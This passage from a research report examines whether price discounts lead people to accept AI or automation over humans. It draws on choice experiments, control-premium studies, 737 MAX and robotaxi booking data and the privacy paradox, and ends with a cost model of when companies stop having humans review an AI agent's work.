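| $100 | 33% | 50% | 59% |
| $200 | 11% | 33% | 50% |

With a $200 discount, one in nine of the very price-sensitive customers stays with a human, compared with half of the least price-sensitive. If the very price-sensitive customers are mostly poor, someone who saw only their purchases might conclude that poorer people like machines more, even though both groups have the same preferences between humans and machines.

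In the tuberculosis study, higher-income patients minded extra costs less and had a stronger preference for physician involvement, both of which raise willingness to pay. However, Xu and colleagues print the same coefficient, 0.673, for both effects. It can't be right for price, because it would mean that wealthier patients strongly preferred higher prices. The study therefore supports the direction of the difference between income groups but not its size. Xu and colleagues recommend subsidies for poorer patients.

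Insurance weakens the effect of price on the patient. Nearly all the tuberculosis patients had national health insurance, and they were told that an insurer or health care institution would pay whatever they did not. Suppose a human consultation costs $100 more than an AI one and the insurer pays 90% of the difference. The patient saves only $10 by choosing the AI, and in the example 65% would still choose the human. But the insurer saves $90 each time a patient chooses the AI, so it has a strong reason to steer patients toward the AI or stop covering the human. An experiment on patients' own costs can't detect that pressure.

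The payments in all these experiments were hypothetical, so the results are subject to the errors in both directions described earlier. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of health care choices, which is encouraging for the method in general. But none of the studies they reviewed compared people's answers about AI with what they did afterwards.

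We can't assume that medical prices apply to banking, law or public services. A patient may value a doctor's sympathy as well as their judgment, while someone appealing a rejected loan may care only about whether the decision is correct, which would make a human reviewer worth less to them. The loan applicant may also have no insurer to share the cost, and a $100 fee is especially hard to pay after being refused a loan. An experiment on such appeals would need to vary the fee, the accuracy of the original decision and the reviewer's power to reverse it, since applicants have little reason to pay for a human who can only repeat the machine's decision.

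## What do people choose in experiments when their own money is at stake?

Patients in the experiments on medical AI saw prices they never had to pay. In a laboratory, economists can pay participants according to their choices, so someone who insists on deciding for herself may earn less. The control premium is the expected earnings people give up to decide for themselves. If it is large, people will delegate to an AI agent only if doing so saves them a lot of money.

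### The price of deciding for oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a quiz to measure how much money people would give up to control their own payoffs. Each participant had an anonymous human partner. Participants previewed every question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. They then chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. Someone who cared only about money would always choose the bet they had rated more likely to pay.

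By that rule, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings as a result.

Suppose a winning bet pays $20, and a participant gives herself a 50% chance of winning and her partner a 56% chance. A bet on herself is worth $10 on average and a bet on her partner is worth $11.20, so she gives up $1.20 if she still bets on herself. If she switches once her partner's chance reaches 57%, her premium is between $1.20 and $1.40, and the midpoint is a reasonable estimate. In an earlier working paper, Owens and colleagues (2012) made this calculation for 68 people and found an average gap of 5.97 percentage points. With a $20 prize, that gap is worth $1.19, or 15% of the $8.04 that the average bet earned. The 8% figure comes from a stricter method, which assigns a premium of zero to anyone who never knowingly took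 the worse bet.

Participants varied widely around the average. On the stricter method, 45 of 69 had no premium, 18 paid for control, and six paid to avoid it. Those who paid were also sensitive to the price. Participants made most of the costly bets when the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, control would have cost over $4, and participants almost always took the better bet.

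In the usual sessions, where the screen reminded participants of the chances they had stated, they bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, according to the working paper. When the screen showed the two questions instead, they did so 64.9% of the time. The difference falls just short of the usual level of statistical significance, but it suggests that people choose control less often when they can see what it costs them.

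In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) used algorithms instead of human partners. Their 50 participants repeatedly chose between two colored shapes, one of which won £10. They could guess, which was worth £5 on average because no rule determined the winner, or delegate to an algorithm whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. The average participant was equally likely to guess or delegate when the algorithm was worth £8.15, which is £3.15 more than a guess. This difference is the control premium. The average participant was therefore slightly more likely to guess than to delegate to a free algorithm that was right 80% of the time, which was worth £8.

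Overconfidence explains about a fifth of this premium. Participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time, and when the researchers used each person's own estimate in place of the true 50%, the premium fell to £2.50.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that participants knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how often they had made the right decision about delegating were accurate on average. But participants could know they had made mistakes without knowing that nearly all of those mistakes were failures to delegate. Some of the mistakes may have come from poor arithmetic. These participants had to combine a success rate with a fee, while the quiz players compared two percentages, which may help explain why these participants' premium was so much larger.

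### Is the reluctance about AI or about giving up control?

The quiz players could delegate only to a person, and the people choosing shapes only to an algorithm, so neither experiment shows whether people are more reluctant to delegate to a machine than to a person. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

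If people were reluctant to delegate mainly because they distrusted AI, they should have chosen the human more often. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore suggest that much of what researchers call algorithm aversion may be a general wish to keep control. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) also found across three studies that people preferred to delegate to AI. Explaining how the delegate would reach its decisions made people more willing to rely on a human, but not on AI.

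Not everyone wants control. *Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, found that most people value making a choice even when it brings them no practical benefit, but that a substantial minority would rather not choose. Willingness to delegate also depends on the task. In a lottery experiment described in TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the option with the highest average payoff. Fewer accepted an algorithm that tried to choose what they would have chosen themselves. They may not have enjoyed choosing lotteries, and the first algorithm's goal was easy to understand.

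People prefer not to make some decisions because they are unpleasant. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a choice between two real donations, one for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision, either to another participant or to an AI, depending on the version of the experiment. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, significantly more delegated when the delegate was an AI. This is surprising because people usually say machines should not make moral decisions.

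The donation did not affect participants' own pay, so money can't explain the result. Hüholt and Szech think people were shifting responsibility. Participants rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. They knew nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, which left them free to believe whatever made delegation easier to justify.

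Money can make delegating to AI more tempting. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal or train it on examples than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. Close control was a disadvantage for them because it would have required them to ask openly for something dishonest.

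### When a decision could lead to a loss

People tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) hoped to use loss aversion to make algorithms more popular. They reasoned that people who fear losing money should be more willing to choose an algorithm if it is less likely than a person to lose it.

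In one experiment, 200 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany did 50 rounds of a tiring coding task to earn money. Half received €5 in cash and then faced an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could gain €3. Everyone had to leave the investment to either an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm had a 70% chance of the good outcome and the expert had a 60% chance, so students in both groups would finish with an average of €4.10 if they chose the algorithm and €3.80 if they chose the expert.

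Only 9% of students chose the human expert over the algorithm when they could gain, but 23% did when they could lose. With 100 students in each group, the true difference could be between about 4 and 24 percentage points. Bizer and colleagues suggest that a loss felt more serious, and they cite earlier experiments in which people were more averse to algorithms when the decision was more serious.

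Candrian and Scherer had found the reverse, with the preference for AI over human agents strongest when decisions involved losses. In two other experiments, it made no difference whether people faced gains or losses. In the shapes experiment, participants delegated 29% of the time whether they stood to win £10 or lose it. In the donation experiment, people delegated to AI more often than to a human, both when choosing who would receive money and when choosing which donation to destroy.

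The results may conflict because the German students could not decide for themselves. They could only choose between the algorithm and the expert, so the experiment measured which delegate they preferred and left out the control premium. They also knew the exact odds and had worked for the money. These differences don't fully explain why fear of a loss favored the human in one laboratory and the AI in another, and a company or regulator would be unwise to rely on either result.

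Both advisers in Bizer and colleagues' experiment were free, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when the loss is the price of the human adviser, as in the earlier example of a $20 surcharge. Such a surcharge could push people toward the machine even if the risk of a bad outcome pushes them toward the human.

### Pay, returns and overpriced advice

Most people who use AI at work are spending an employer's money, and how much they care about the result may depend on how they are paid. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 participants to estimate prices and gave many of the participants advice from an algorithm. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Those paid for accuracy and those in the tournament both relied on the algorithm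 more than those on fixed pay.

Studies from 1986 and 1990 found that incentives made people use an algorithm less. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the price experiment, explains that the incentives seemed to encourage people to put unproductive effort into their own judgments instead. In the newer experiment, participants also spent longer on the task when their pay depended on the result, but they used the algorithm more. Describing the algorithm as partly based on human expertise increased reliance too, especially among people on fixed pay. Participants always made the final estimate themselves, so the experiment shows how money affects the use of advice, but not whether they would have let the algorithm decide.

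Participants in a study by Germann and Merkle (2023) gave priority to returns and had no strong preference between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm, according to the literature review in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The same review describes a 2023 experiment by Holzmeister and co-authors in which clients were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human expert, though those who did delegate would pay similar amounts for either. But in a 2025 study by Yang and co-authors, customers were more likely to follow financial advice from a human and an AI together than from an AI alone, particularly for risky investments. Some investors therefore seem to care about more than the return, perhaps because the returns on risky investments are harder to predict.

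Hanaki and colleagues measured how much people would pay for advice. For each stock, participants saw a graph of its price over 12 months and forecast its price 30 days later. A forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. Participants then stated the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, for advice on the same stocks. One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, another from professional analysts, and a third from students. The experimenters used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery described earlier, so participants had no reason to understate what the advice was worth to them.

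Under these rules, advice that costs 5 points pays for itself only if it brings the forecast at least 5 percentage points closer to the true price. Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was the worst of the three, and relied on it as heavily as others relied on the analysts' advice. They paid more than the advice earned them. People often misunderstand the lottery, but that confusion should have affected their offers for all three kinds of advice in the same way.

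A second experiment tested whether participants overpaid because a detailed description made the algorithm sound impressive or because they had too little chance to learn. Detailed descriptions did not significantly raise offers, and participants still overpaid when they received more frequent feedback, including how much they had gained or lost after paying for the advice. They adjusted their offers mainly when their forecasts became more accurate and gave less weight to whether the improvement was worth its price.

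People can learn from their earnings when the comparison is simple. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes an experiment in which participants played games of strategy either themselves or through an AI. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned less. They only had to compare two totals, whereas the forecasters had to subtract a fee from an uncertain improvement. Delegation also reduced cooperation in three of the four games, so a choice that seemed profitable to one player could leave another worse off.

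The forecasting experiment suggests that an algorithm may not always need a discount to compete with a human expert. People may pay extra for the algorithm if they think it is more sophisticated, and a low price would then only add to their existing preference.

### A worse rating, but the same payment

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, provide the clearest contrast between what people say about AI and what they do with their money. They asked 654 people in the United States to read the same short story by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Half read that AI had written it, and the rest believed it was by the novelist Jason Brown, whose style GPT-4 had imitated.

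The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the end. They also asked how many minutes, up to six, participants would spend copying out text for it. A lottery again determined the required amount.

In one experiment, people who thought AI had written a story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on a combined index of quality. They found it more predictable and less authentic, but they offered almost the same amount to finish it. The average offers were roughly 18 cents and differed by 0.2 cents between the groups, while the time people were willing to work differed by 0.04 minutes. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the AI label on payment.

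Participants then said whether they would have offered a different amount for writing by the other kind of author. Just over a third (36.6%) said they would pay more for human writing, and only 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Most of those who would pay more for human writing said it was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet the people in this group who thought AI had written the story offered about as much as those who thought Brown had, although they rated it half a standard deviation lower. The group had only about 240 members, so the experiment could have missed a difference in offers of perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation.

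The result fits the earlier suggestion that people overstate a preference when it reflects well on them, though they weren't necessarily lying. Someone may sincerely think worse of AI writing and still want to know how the story ends. Abel and Johnson point out that their participants were already halfway through the story, and that an AI label might have stopped some of them from starting it. The choices were also private, whereas a reader who buys a novel by a human author can show it to her friends.

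The experiment is less informative about AI agents, because a reader who is disappointed by a story has lost only a few minutes. A customer who lets an agent manage her savings has more reason to act on her doubts. Abel and Johnson also did not offer the AI story at a lower price. But if readers will pay the same for both, as they did here, even a small discount could attract many of them to the AI version.

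### The right to override

Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed more than 110 experiments on how people interact with machines and concluded that acceptance of automated decisions depends on the kind of task, how well people expect the machine to perform, and how people and machines share the decision. A company can fairly easily change how the decision is shared by letting the customer overrule the machine.

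*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* describes an experiment in which participants competed as sellers in a market. They could set their own prices or use an algorithm that had learned by trial and error in simulations. In one version, sellers who delegated had no further control over the price. In another, the algorithm recommended prices and the seller could override them. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86%, and participants delegated significantly more when they could override the algorithm. Bizer and colleagues cite a similar 2018 finding by Dietvorst and co-authors that people were more willing to use an imperfect but superior algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

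The control premium would predict this. Suppose an agent saves a traveler $20, but making the booking herself is worth $25 to her, so she refuses the agent. If a right to override reduces the value of the control she gives up to $10, the agent leaves her $10 better off and she accepts. A company that wants more customers therefore has a reason to offer an override, at least while it costs little to provide.

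But a large enough discount can lead someone to give up the override. If she values it at $25 and an agent without one saves her $40, she is $15 better off and prefers the agent she can't correct. The pricing experiment did not test this trade, because the override was free. An override also protects people only if they notice when to use it, and the experiment measured how many people wanted one, not how well they would use it.

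### How much can small stakes tell us?

The sums in these experiments were smaller than they look. The researchers paid only a third of the quiz players for their bets, and paid each of them for just one bet out of ten. A participant who gave up $1.19 on a single bet therefore gave up about 4 cents on average. In the shapes experiment, where the researchers paid the average result of ten randomly chosen rounds, failing to delegate reduced the typical person's pay by about 70 pence in total. A German student who chose the human expert gave up 30 cents.

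Researchers pay participants for only a few randomly selected choices so that they can ask many questions. In theory, each choice should still matter as much as if it were the only one. In practice, someone may keep control when it costs her a few cents but give it up when it costs a week's wages. The opposite could also happen, since people have more reason to want control over a serious decision. No participant risked her savings or her health. In the shapes experiment and the one with German students, participants also knew the algorithm's exact chance of success, which real customers seldom know.

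Experiments with small stakes can show that a preference exists and test what affects it, as when the same people delegate more to an AI than to a human, or when hundreds of readers offer the same for a story they rate lower. It is much harder to infer from them how large the control premium would be when more money is at stake. If control is worth about a dollar to people whatever the decision, a traveler booking a $600 trip will give it up to save $20, but if it is worth 8% to 15% of what is at stake, she would need to save $48 to $90. These experiments don't show which is true, and purchases in real markets are better evidence.

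## Do people act on their stated fears when they buy?

Experimenters can't ask people to board a plane with a reputation for crashing, but airlines have sold tickets for one, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes an automated anti-stall system, MCAS, malfunctioned and forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it (Calder, 2021, *Boeing 737 Max fears have not affected bookings*). Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing changed the system and added pilot training before the plane flew again.

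A passenger who boards a 737 MAX is trusting her life to automation that has failed before, though she isn't choosing a machine over a person, because two pilots still fly every plane. Pollsters had asked thousands of people beforehand whether they would board one.

### What travelers said

In a spring 2019 survey of 2,000 US airline passengers by Atmosphere Research, a travel consultancy, only 14% were certain that they would board a 737 MAX in the first six months after airlines brought it back, and more than two in five said they would take a less convenient or more expensive flight to avoid it (The Points Guy, *Study*, 2019). The 14% excludes people who would probably fly on the plane, but other polls also showed reluctance. In December 2020, after the US Federal Aviation Administration had cleared the plane, 57% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they were unlikely to fly on one.

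The investment bank UBS, which had also surveyed passengers about pilotless planes, predicted far less avoidance. AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX* gives the main figures from UBS's survey of 1,000 US residents. About 70% had some hesitation about booking a 737 MAX, and 12% of those with concerns said that continued safe operation would not reassure them. Multiplying the two gives UBS's estimate that 8% would never fly on the plane. But two-thirds of respondents rarely checked the type of aircraft. If only a third of the 8% check, just under 3% of passengers would actually avoid it, which matches UBS's final estimate.

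That calculation assumes frightened people are no more likely to check than anyone else, which is doubtful. If all of them checked, the figure would go back up to 8%. It also leaves out people who would avoid the plane for a few months and then start flying on it again. The 3% is also based on a survey, though UBS sensibly asked people how they book as well as how they feel. Travel Market Report quotes Atmosphere as saying that, despite its survey result, it did not expect 40% of passengers to avoid the plane, but warning airlines that even a tenth of the avoidance in the survey could be a problem.

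### What travelers booked

The most careful study of bookings is Zhang's (2020) MIT master's thesis, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*. It was supervised by Arnold Barnett, a statistician who since the 1980s has studied how passengers respond to crashes. Zhang used the seat maps on airlines' websites to count the seats already taken on future flights. American Airlines flew from Miami to New York's LaGuardia airport 12 times a day and planned to switch five of those flights to the 737 MAX on August 18, 2020. Zhang compared the two weeks before that date with the two weeks after.

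On the five flights, customers took an average of 29.6 seats before the switch and 29.0 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the fare, the day and the departure time, Zhang estimated that a 737 MAX had 1.7 fewer occupied seats than another plane, which falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). Working back from that p-value gives a plausible range of about 12% fewer passengers to 1% more. That is compatible with UBS's 3%, and even with 8%, but not with two in five passengers avoiding the plane. Zhang found no avoidance on an Air Canada route from Calgary to Toronto, although the pandemic had left many of those flights with no bookings.

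Zhang collected the American data on March 1, 2020, more than five months before the scheduled August flights, so the thesis describes people who book early. The 737 MAX was still grounded in August. Customers with the cheapest tickets could not choose a seat when they booked, so seat maps also undercount the travelers who would be most tempted by a low fare.

American brought the 737 MAX back on December 29, 2020. It told passengers in advance that they would be on one and let them switch to another aircraft at no extra cost. In the first week, 13 of the 14 flights were more than 90% full (Skift, 2021), while American's flights had averaged 65% full over the first nine months of the year. The Brazilian airline Gol resumed 737 MAX flights three weeks before American. It filled 81% of its seats that December, one percentage point less than a year before, though that figure also covers its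 older 737s.

Full planes are weaker evidence than they look. It was a holiday week, aviation enthusiasts had booked the first flights, and people willing to fly during a pandemic may have been unusually tolerant of risk. More importantly, two flights a day on a busy route don't need many customers, so even if 57% of travelers had refused to board, the other 43% could have filled them. That explanation became less plausible as airlines put the plane on more routes. In August 2021, *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) reported that most passengers did not know they were on a 737 MAX, and that those who knew didn't seem to care.

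### Was it the price?

Lower fares do not seem to explain why passengers flew on the 737 MAX despite their fear. In Zhang's data, the five flights were on average $7.38 cheaper than the others on the route before the switch to the 737 MAX and $9.64 cheaper after it, an extra discount of about $2.

In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), Barnett predicted that the plane would fly full, partly because airlines' pricing software would cut fares on any flight that passengers avoided. So a flight could be full even though some passengers avoided it, and reports of American's first week did not mention fares. But the case of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, an earlier plane, suggests that passengers can return without discounts. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, regulators grounded the type for over a month, yet within six months passenger data showed no sign that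 people were avoiding it. Zhang notes that ticket prices on a given route were fixed at the time, so airlines could not have won passengers back by charging less to fly on the DC-10.

Price may have had a less direct effect by drawing passengers' attention away from the plane. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2019, 57% said ticket price was the most important factor when they bought a flight, and 3% said the aircraft's maker or model. Only 43% could identify the 737 MAX as the plane that had crashed. Someone who picks the cheapest flight without learning which plane it uses hasn't weighed the saving against a fear of that plane.

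Ignorance can't fully explain why passengers stayed on their flights, since American told them the type of jet. They may have stayed because switching was inconvenient. The airline charged no fee, but it moved people to the next available flight, which might leave hours later. Henry Harteveldt, who runs Atmosphere, told Skift that once people are at the airport, few make a big change to their plans over the type of jet.

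Many passengers may also have had good reason to change their minds. People surveyed in 2019 were thinking of an unrepaired plane. By the time it returned, aviation authorities around the world had spent well over a year examining it. One traveler told Fortune (2020) that, after so much scrutiny, the 737 MAX had "got to be safer than other planes". Barnett thought it far-fetched to doubt the experts' collective judgment. If so, what people did was consistent with what they had said, because the facts had changed. The December 2020 poll is harder to explain this way, because the Federal Aviation Administration had already approved the repairs.

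Passengers sometimes act on their fear when they think a danger is still present. Bookings on DC-10s dropped substantially right after another crash, in Iowa in 1989, and took months to recover. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine exploded and killed a passenger in 2018. A year after the September 11 attacks, US air traffic was still down 9%, although a weak economy and longer security lines probably account for some of that. Skift later reported that an Alaska Airlines executive had acknowledged "book away", meaning that some customers chose other flights, after a panel blew out of one of the airline's 737 MAXs in January 2024. Even so, Alaska Air Group (2024) announced record first-quarter revenue.

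Anger seems to lead to even less action than fear. In 2017, after security officers dragged a bloodied passenger off a United Airlines plane, 44% of people who knew of the incident told pollsters they would pay 30% more and change planes rather than fly nonstop with United. Barnett reports that the actual boycott was too small to detect and United's traffic and profits rose. The higher price may well have deterred would-be boycotters, but they would also have had to change planes.

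### Paying more for a car without a driver

Robotaxi passengers do choose a machine over a person, and in San Francisco many of them have paid extra for it. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected nearly 90,000 price offers there in March and April 2025, according to CleanTechnica (2025), and repeated the exercise from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* sets the average fares side by side. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, sends cars with no driver, while Uber and Lyft mostly send human drivers:

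| | Spring 2025 | Turn of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 12.7% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27.3% |

The premium for a driverless ride over an Uber fell from $4.85 to $2.22, and nearly three-quarters of that drop came from Uber raising its fares.

These are quoted prices, so they don't show how many people accepted them. They probably also overstate the true premium, because quoted fares normally leave out tips. A $3 tip to an Uber driver would have covered more than half of the gap in 2025 and all of it by the start of 2026. But plenty of people did accept Waymo's prices. *As the race for autonomy heats up* (Molla) reports that the company was selling over a quarter of a million rides a week in June 2025. By August 2026, robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco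 and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to an estimate by the data company YipitData cited in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

Some riders evidently like having no driver. An Obi executive spoke of a "real preference" for sometimes riding without one. Others were paying for the novelty, but Obi's chief executive said in early 2026 that it was already wearing off in the Bay Area and that Waymo would probably have to keep its prices more competitive. Still, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Waymo began inviting those riders to pay $29.99 a month for priority matching, free cancellations and 10% of their fares back as credit. At an average fare of $19.69, a subscriber needs about 15 rides a month to earn back the fee through credits alone. The company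 must think it has customers who ride that often or who will pay for a shorter wait.

Waymo's high prices don't mean that riders ignore price. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the area at the start of 2026, so it could fill them with its keenest customers. Tesla charged less, an average of $8.17, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). But it had only about 156 cars, so customers had a long wait. Its low fares were probably a subsidy to attract customers. Because its cars still carried a human safety monitor, those fares can't show how many people would give up a human for half the price.

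### Who gets in

While Waymo was growing, most Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in one, and 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Kelley Blue Book reports that 53% of respondents said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

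But these may be different people from the ones who ride. Only 5% of the adults in Pew's survey had ever been in a driverless car. Of those, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The people who are comfortable but have never ridden make up between 4% and 5% of all adults, almost as many as have ever ridden, so robotaxi companies could nearly double their customers without persuading anyone who is afraid.

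Riders differ from non-riders in other ways too. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber customers who first tried Waymo in the second half of 2025. Before that, they had taken 72% more Uber trips than customers in the same cities who never tried it. They then cut their Uber trips by 13.8%, while the other customers cut theirs by 13.2%. On average, the new Waymo riders reduced their trips with human drivers about as much as the other customers did, and their total number of rides grew.

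A ride may also make people less afraid. Riders are more comfortable than everyone else, but this could be because the experience reassured them or because only comfortable people took the first ride, and a single survey can't separate the two. Trends over time also conflict. Obi (2026) found that 63% of people in states with robotaxis were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, up from 35% in spring 2025, though safety was still their main concern. Yet AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined in a national sample of licensed drivers. Familiarity could explain the difference, since Obi surveyed people only in places where they can see the cars on the road. But Obi also makes its money from ride-hailing, and a 28-point jump in less than a year is large enough that its two samples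 may not have been comparable.

A robotaxi company could test whether lower prices overcome fear by asking people who have never ridden how afraid they are, then sending them first-ride discounts of random size. If a free ride brought in many of the frightened people, the price would have outweighed their fear. Whether they later paid full fare would show if the ride had removed that fear.

### Cheap robotaxis in Wuhan

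The Chinese technology company Baidu has run robotaxis in Wuhan at heavily subsidized fares, roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares. Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed 336 people there, 60% of whom had used the service. Respondents ranked a robotaxi, an ordinary taxi, public transport and a private car for ten trips, with fares and times taken from real apps. Sensitivity to cost and a general intention to use the robotaxi were the two strongest predictors of choosing it, while the role of trust was less clear.

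Wheeler and colleagues found the opposite in their survey about AI agents, where trust mattered far more than expected savings. Perhaps trust matters most before people have used a machine, and price matters more once the machine is common in their city. However, the rankings were hypothetical, and more than 80% of respondents were between 20 and 39. In the one trip that Cai and Wang print, the discount was also smaller than the headline figure suggests, with the robotaxi costing ¥10.42 and the taxi ¥12.

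Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had ridden in robotaxis in Chinese cities, all of them under 30. Low cost was a main reason for the first ride, along with curiosity and recommendations from people they knew. Some still felt anxious about having no control over the car, so a low fare can evidently persuade a worried person to ride. Others were not afraid, because they thought the robotaxi's caution and obedience to the law made it safer than a human driver.

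### A pizza for your friends' addresses

Economists and lawyers have argued for years about a similar gap, called the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value their privacy but give away personal data for very little. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports an experiment on MIT undergraduates who had signed up to receive $100 in bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group free pizza in return. Students offered pizza were less likely to protect their friends by entering false addresses, and those who had said they cared about privacy responded to the offer much as the others did.

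Because the offer was random, this is better evidence of the effect of an incentive than anything from airlines or robotaxis. But convenience also influenced the students, without any discount. When they chose a digital wallet for the bitcoin, many took whichever one the researchers had happened to list first, even if another would have suited their stated views on privacy better.

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) argues that there is no paradox to explain. Surveys ask how much people value privacy in general, whereas a student offered pizza for her friends' email addresses is judging the risk of one disclosure. She can care a great deal about surveillance and still reasonably think that sharing the addresses is harmless. Her choice reflects her view of that risk and is little evidence of how much she values privacy. The same argument applies to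 someone who wants humans to control AI and lets an agent order her groceries. It is less convincing when people can't judge the risk, as with data that a company may later combine or sell, or when any risk falls on others, as it did on the students' friends in the pizza experiment.

### How often price was the reason

Price clearly outweighed a stated concern only in the pizza experiment, where the concern may have been slight. It probably did so for some riders in China, and it may have kept some angry customers flying United. The 737 MAX filled up with almost no measured discount, and better explanations than price are that passengers trusted the repair, didn't know about the plane or didn't want to change flights. Waymo's riders paid a premium, which is better explained by self-selection.

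The evidence in these cases falls well short of showing that people drop their principles as soon as something is cheaper. But customers may not notice when a safeguard is removed, which is hardly more comforting for anyone who hopes they will insist on human oversight. A discount at least gives them a reason to notice. Two-thirds of the passengers UBS surveyed rarely checked what they were flying on, so they would not have needed a discount to fly without the safeguard.

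## Why does oversight become harder to pay for as AI gets cheaper?

Passengers and patients can choose whether to use a machine, but the company that runs it usually decides how much human checking it gets. A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, for example, can have an employee check all, some or none of the payments before they go out. Each check costs wages but helps only if the agent has made a mistake and the employee notices it.

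### When a review pays

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four numbers:

- c, the cost of reviewing one task
- p, the chance that the agent has made an error in it
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss the company avoids when the reviewer catches an error

On average a review saves p × d × L, so it pays when:

c < p × d × L

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, an employee catches 70% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. A review takes five minutes of an employee who costs $60 an hour, so c is $5. The review saves an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $7, so the company pays for it. Then a better agent cuts the error rate to 0.2%. The same review now saves only $2.80, less than the $5 it costs, so the company stops reviewing payments, even though errors still cost it an average of $4 per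 payment.

Stopping the reviews lets more mistakes through. In 10,000 payments, the old agent made 50 errors, of which employees caught 35 and missed 15. The new agent makes 20, and employees catch none. The company is still better off, because reviews and missed errors used to cost it $8 per payment and errors now cost it $4 per payment. If the company bears the whole loss, dropping the reviews is efficient, since the employees' time is worth more elsewhere.

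The company can do even better if it knows which payments are risky. Suppose one payment in ten goes to a new supplier, and the agent gets 1.1% of those wrong but only 0.1% of the rest, which keeps the average at 0.2%. Reviewing a payment to a new supplier is worth $15.40. If employees check only those payments, reviews cost an average of 50 cents per payment, and about 12 errors get through per 10,000 payments, fewer than when employees checked all of the old agent's payments.

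Engineers can similarly concentrate their checking on the step that matters most. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) relays an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. The engineer kept control of that decision without having to supervise the repair. So a drop in human reviews is not by itself evidence of harm.

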